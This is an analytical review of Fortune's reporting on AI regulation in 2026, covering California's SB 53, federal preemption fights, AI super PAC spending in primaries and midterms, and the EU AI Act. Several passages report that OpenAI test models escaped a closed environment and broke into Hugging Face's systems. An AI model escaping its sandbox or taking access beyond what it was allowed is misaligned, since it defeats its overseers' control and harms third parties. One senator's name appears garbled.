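Fortune changed Nolan's article on the day it appeared. The news aggregator AllMind seems to have kept the original headline in *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, where it ends with "watchdog claims". The new headline leads with OpenAI's denial. Fortune also moved the company's statement that it was complying with the law higher in the story, and explained the purpose of the safety report more clearly. It disclosed all three changes in a note at the end. Fortune was right to change the headline, because the original was too strong for an allegation that no authority had examined.

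Nolan wrote that penalties could run into millions of dollars, though the state would have to prove several violations to reach that total because the maximum is $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office told her that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

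Fortune returned to the allegation in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted Johnston, whom she called Johnson, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The question was fair for the newer models, but the break-in does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

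The July article also contradicts the February one. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as "legally binding under California law". In July she called the Preparedness Framework "a voluntary commitment" and mentioned that the EU requires such a policy, but not that California does. The February description is closer to SB 53, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under it. But a company can also keep a separate voluntary policy. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53 and left its fuller policy voluntary.

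### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Fortune covered the request four days later in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

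Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI had "lobbied against the legislation" in 2025, while Nolan had written only that it did not endorse the bill. Lehane's letter asked Newsom for a way around the state's requirements but not for a veto, which supports a description between the two. OpenAI praised SB 53 once Newsom had signed it, and later backed the New York and Illinois laws, which The Next Web describes as stronger. This was a large change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright.

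Fortune spent much of its article on the possibility that stricter rules would protect OpenAI from competition. Its only source for this was Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI. Kimura said that the cost of extra staff, technology and internal reviews would burden smaller developers and create a regulatory "moat" around established ones, but that the protections might still be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez supported the argument with a 2025 quote from OpenAI: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." He attributed the quote to the letter to Newsom, but it comes from OpenAI's post introducing the letter. In that post, the company was asking the state to exempt small developers.

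The moat argument holds only if the new rules apply to small companies. SB 53's framework requirement starts at $500 million in revenue, and Quiroz-Gutierrez allowed for this by writing that the rules might "eventually apply to more companies". At the current threshold, the costs would fall mostly on rivals such as Google and Meta, which can afford them. Nair, in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, also calls OpenAI's strategy a moat, but reports that the company wanted national rules to exempt start-ups and open models.

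A more plausible commercial motive seems to be that a legal requirement would make OpenAI's large competitors bear costs similar to its own. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had paused some training.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the law had a gap, which KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had described in July. The law required companies to report incidents that killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and it excluded the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. At the August hearing, an Office of Emergency Services official confirmed that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Wiener told the site that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

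Quiroz-Gutierrez did not tell Fortune's readers about this gap in the law. He wrote that companies must generally report a loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages", so readers could think the break-in was reportable. Leaving out the gap is more serious than relying on one executive, because the gap is the best argument for changing the law.

OpenAI's proposal would have only partly closed the gap because, as Fortune and The Next Web describe it, the company asked for monitoring and better security but not a lower threshold for reporting. A developer could discover a break-in while monitoring its models and still have no duty to tell the state. Hugging Face's chief executive had gone further on 3 August, calling for AI companies to be required to disclose hacks by their agents. Calvin teased OpenAI about its claim to have supported SB 53, but he welcomed its request because the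 idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and there is no sign that legislators acted on it. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. In November Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed to secure fuller reporting of serious incidents, among other things. The proposal could return, since SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates every year.

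In November 2026, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He accused the company of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, of obstructing his investigation. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

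## What has Fortune reported on the fights in Washington and Brussels?

While California and New York were writing safety laws, the White House and much of the AI industry tried to stop states from regulating AI at all through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress has so far refused, and much of Fortune's reporting on the subject covers the money AI executives and investors have since put into elections.

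### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. To satisfy budget rules, senators changed it to apply only to states that wanted money from a $500 million infrastructure programme. In *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, Perrigo and Chow (2025) reported for Time that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then tried a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's online safety. About 140 advocacy groups, including Encode, objected that its vague wording would let technology companies challenge nearly any state law in court. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

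The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Most Democrats opposed the moratorium, so a few Republican opponents were enough to defeat it, and its Republican supporters dropped it once they lacked the votes. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, may have done so by mistake after 4 a.m.

Fortune reported in August 2025 that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the ten-year moratorium. Perrigo and Chow described OpenAI's and Google's positions a little more loosely, as support for blocking state rules to avoid a patchwork. The Fortune article did not mention Anthropic, which had called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, later accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture". People had made the same accusation against OpenAI in 2024.

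### The executive order

Congress also refused to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* reports that the order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The commerce secretary had to identify state laws that conflicted with the order and set conditions on federal broadband money. White House staff had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

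Trump needed Congress because a president can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state's law. Canceling one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) wrote a week later that state AI laws remained enforceable in the meantime.

States kept passing AI laws. Fortune's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026), an Associated Press story it ran in June, named Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among the states with new laws. ABC News published what appears to be the same story as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Fortune's headline was more informative because it added that lawmakers of both parties were ignoring the warning. Federal preemption is hard to pass partly because some Republicans want their states to keep the power to regulate AI.

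### Federal bills and the White House accord

By June 2026, the White House was willing to accept federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age verification in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Free-speech groups objected. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

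The two parties still disagreed about the terms for overriding state laws. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said in the same article that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing".

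In another AP story that Fortune ran in mid-June, Brown and colleagues wrote that there had been "little movement" in Washington towards a national standard. Congress had indeed passed nothing, but they did not mention the Obernolte–Trahan draft or the White House's offer, both less than two weeks old. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September.

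On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord. It includes independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord cannot displace state law because it is voluntary. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies at the meeting, so firms that had disagreed about state laws all took part.

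Congress still had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals, including a revised bill by Trahan. None would override stronger state laws.

### Who pays for the super PACs

Fortune reported the launch of Leading the Future, the industry's main political group, in August 2025. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) named its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. He wrote that the group hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024.

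Quiroz-Gutierrez was careful to name OpenAI's president, not OpenAI, as the backer. But he stated the industry's opinion in his own voice when he wrote that Silicon Valley was trying to block "cumbersome" regulation.

None of the donor lists in Fortune's, the AP's or CNBC's articles includes OpenAI itself. The largest known gifts came from individuals. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to filings reviewed by Fortune and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife are also among the biggest donors. Brockman helps to run OpenAI and would presumably gain if the company did, so OpenAI is still connected to his donations. But the money is legally his own, and nobody should count it as OpenAI's spending. Other news organisations have also counted it that way. Axios' *OpenAI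 has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called Leading the Future "affiliated with OpenAI" and its preferred candidates "pro-OpenAI lawmakers".

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules and is tied to three super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the network, denied that it was simply an Anthropic tool. He told the AP that it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic's gift. "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," he said, adding that both had wealthy supporters.

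Carson's account is plausible but hard to check, because Public First Action does not disclose its donors. The group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, which would make Anthropic's $20 million a quarter of the total. A spokesman told CNBC that the $20 million could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. Fortune did not mention this restriction in either of its June articles. The restriction matters less than it seems, because having $20 million for education lets the group spend more of its other money on elections.

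Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had separately given $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The super PAC raised $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. That PAC got most of its money, nearly $10 million, from Public First Action, whose donors are mostly secret. In an article on the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) described the same PAC as "funded by the AI company Anthropic", which oversimplifies what the filings show.

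### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, the New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group critical of large technology companies, responded that the attack would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

A week before the vote, Brown and colleagues reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores. Groups "partly funded by Anthropic" had spent over $10 million for him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. In its headline, Fortune attributed the groups' spending entirely to Anthropic ("Anthropic spent $10 million to rescue him"), but attributed the spending against Bores to "OpenAI's backers" rather than to OpenAI itself.

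Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Three days later, Rogelberg wrote in Fortune that pro-safety groups had spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him, which adds up to the $27 million in her headline. She attributed the whole sum to "the two AI companies" in her first sentence but described the groups more accurately later in the article.

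Arizona Capitol Times (2026) supported her totals with nearly the same figures and counted three AI-focused PACs on Bores's side. Public First, only one of the groups supporting him, spent roughly $12 million according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, or about $15 million according to Stan's later article. At least $4 million of the $19 million therefore came from other groups, so attributing all of Public First's spending to Anthropic would not account for the full amount.

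The $27 million also leaves out a large non-AI donor. Rogelberg mentioned near the end that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, put $10 million behind Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, about $18 million of spending helped Lasher, almost as much as the AI-safety groups spent on Bores. Lasher was already the favourite, so it is hard to tell whether Leading the Future's advertisements changed the result.

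### Was it a proxy war?

The idea that two companies were fighting through Bores predated Rogelberg's use of it. Lasher used it in his victory speech, telling "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. At a debate in early June, according to Fortune (2026), he had suggested that Bores would be beholden to his technology backers. Another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, called the race "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Leading the Future had encouraged this view by describing Bores as bought by Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) used the phrase "proxy war" four days before Rogelberg did.

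All of these candidates and groups had a reason to make Bores look beholden to a company. The AP described the race better, calling it a "proxy battle for two competing visions" of how government should treat AI, which fits who the donors were.

Despite their spending against each other, CNBC found that both networks wanted some safety rules and differed mainly over preemption. Carson would accept a federal standard that overrode state laws if it were comprehensive. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it, but still punished Bores for the stricter draft. Lasher had also supported the act, and Carson said before the vote that "we win either way".

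By the time of the primary, OpenAI had also shifted to supporting stricter state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to Politico. Dean Ball, OpenAI's incoming head of strategic futures, wrote that one could argue Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Lasher, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on data centres. Ball was giving his own opinion, and OpenAI declined to comment on the group. Still, the group attacked a candidate whom an incoming OpenAI executive might have preferred, so it was not a very good proxy for the company.

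Rogelberg's main source, Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told her that the Manhattan race was the only one so far that both sides had fought. But Fortune had already reported another in the Illinois primaries in March, where a Leading the Future subsidiary spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, and the Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him. The Bores race was still exceptional in its size.

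### What the money achieved

Rogelberg concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return" across 35 elections. She cited Transformer's count of more than $50 million in national spending, with about $22 million from groups that wanted lighter rules and nearly $28 million from pro-safety groups. The groups spent over half of the total on Bores's race, so the national figure is a poor guide to what they did elsewhere.

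Two weeks later, CNBC's count of primary results looked much better for the donors. Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, two had yet to face voters and only Jackson had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These results also contrast with those in Illinois, where Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often". Much of the money spent on losing races there came from cryptocurrency groups. White (2026) noted in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they spent $10.3 million failing to defeat one Senate candidate, Juliana Stratton.

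But a high win rate is weak evidence of influence. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. White made the same criticism after the November elections, writing that the AI and cryptocurrency groups were undefeated in races they "were always going to win". Results in close races are a more useful test of influence.

In *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune that the AI industry's super PACs "had a poor night too" there. Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent about $2.7 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Stan put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million because she counted two of its super PACs. She also cited Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either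 side of the AI fight lost.

In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White reported an early count in which the two industries had lost nine of twelve competitive races. Cryptocurrency groups supplied most of the money in that count, so it is weaker evidence about AI. The losses may also reflect a bad year for Republicans more than a rejection of AI money, since Democrats won control of Congress. Logan Phillips, an election forecaster, told Gioino that outside spending had always been a poor predictor of results.

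The November midterms cast doubt on another of Rogelberg's claims. Under the heading "American voters aren't ready to care about AI", she had cited a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. By the autumn, many voters cared strongly about data centres. Gioino reported that Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centres and energy costs a defining issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in Time, described the same anger in other races. But voters who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily support safety tests on frontier models, so the survey may still have been right about the issue Public First cared about most.

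Rogelberg's verdict has held up better than her evidence. By November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, and Leading the Future still had no national law that preempts state ones. Its donors may still get one from the new Congress. They had also hoped to scare other politicians away from regulation, which Kovacevich thought was a large part of the strategy. But a person familiar with the group's plans told Politico that it was unlikely to repeat its campaign against Bores. Public First can point to the survival of state laws, but the Senate had rejected the moratorium before the group existed.

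### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates high-risk uses such as hiring. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, including safety duties for the most powerful ones. These developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

The companies divided differently in Brussels than in Washington. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models largely in place.

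The Act matters to Fortune's American readers partly because it applies to the same models as the state laws. OpenAI tried to use that overlap in its 2025 letter to Newsom.
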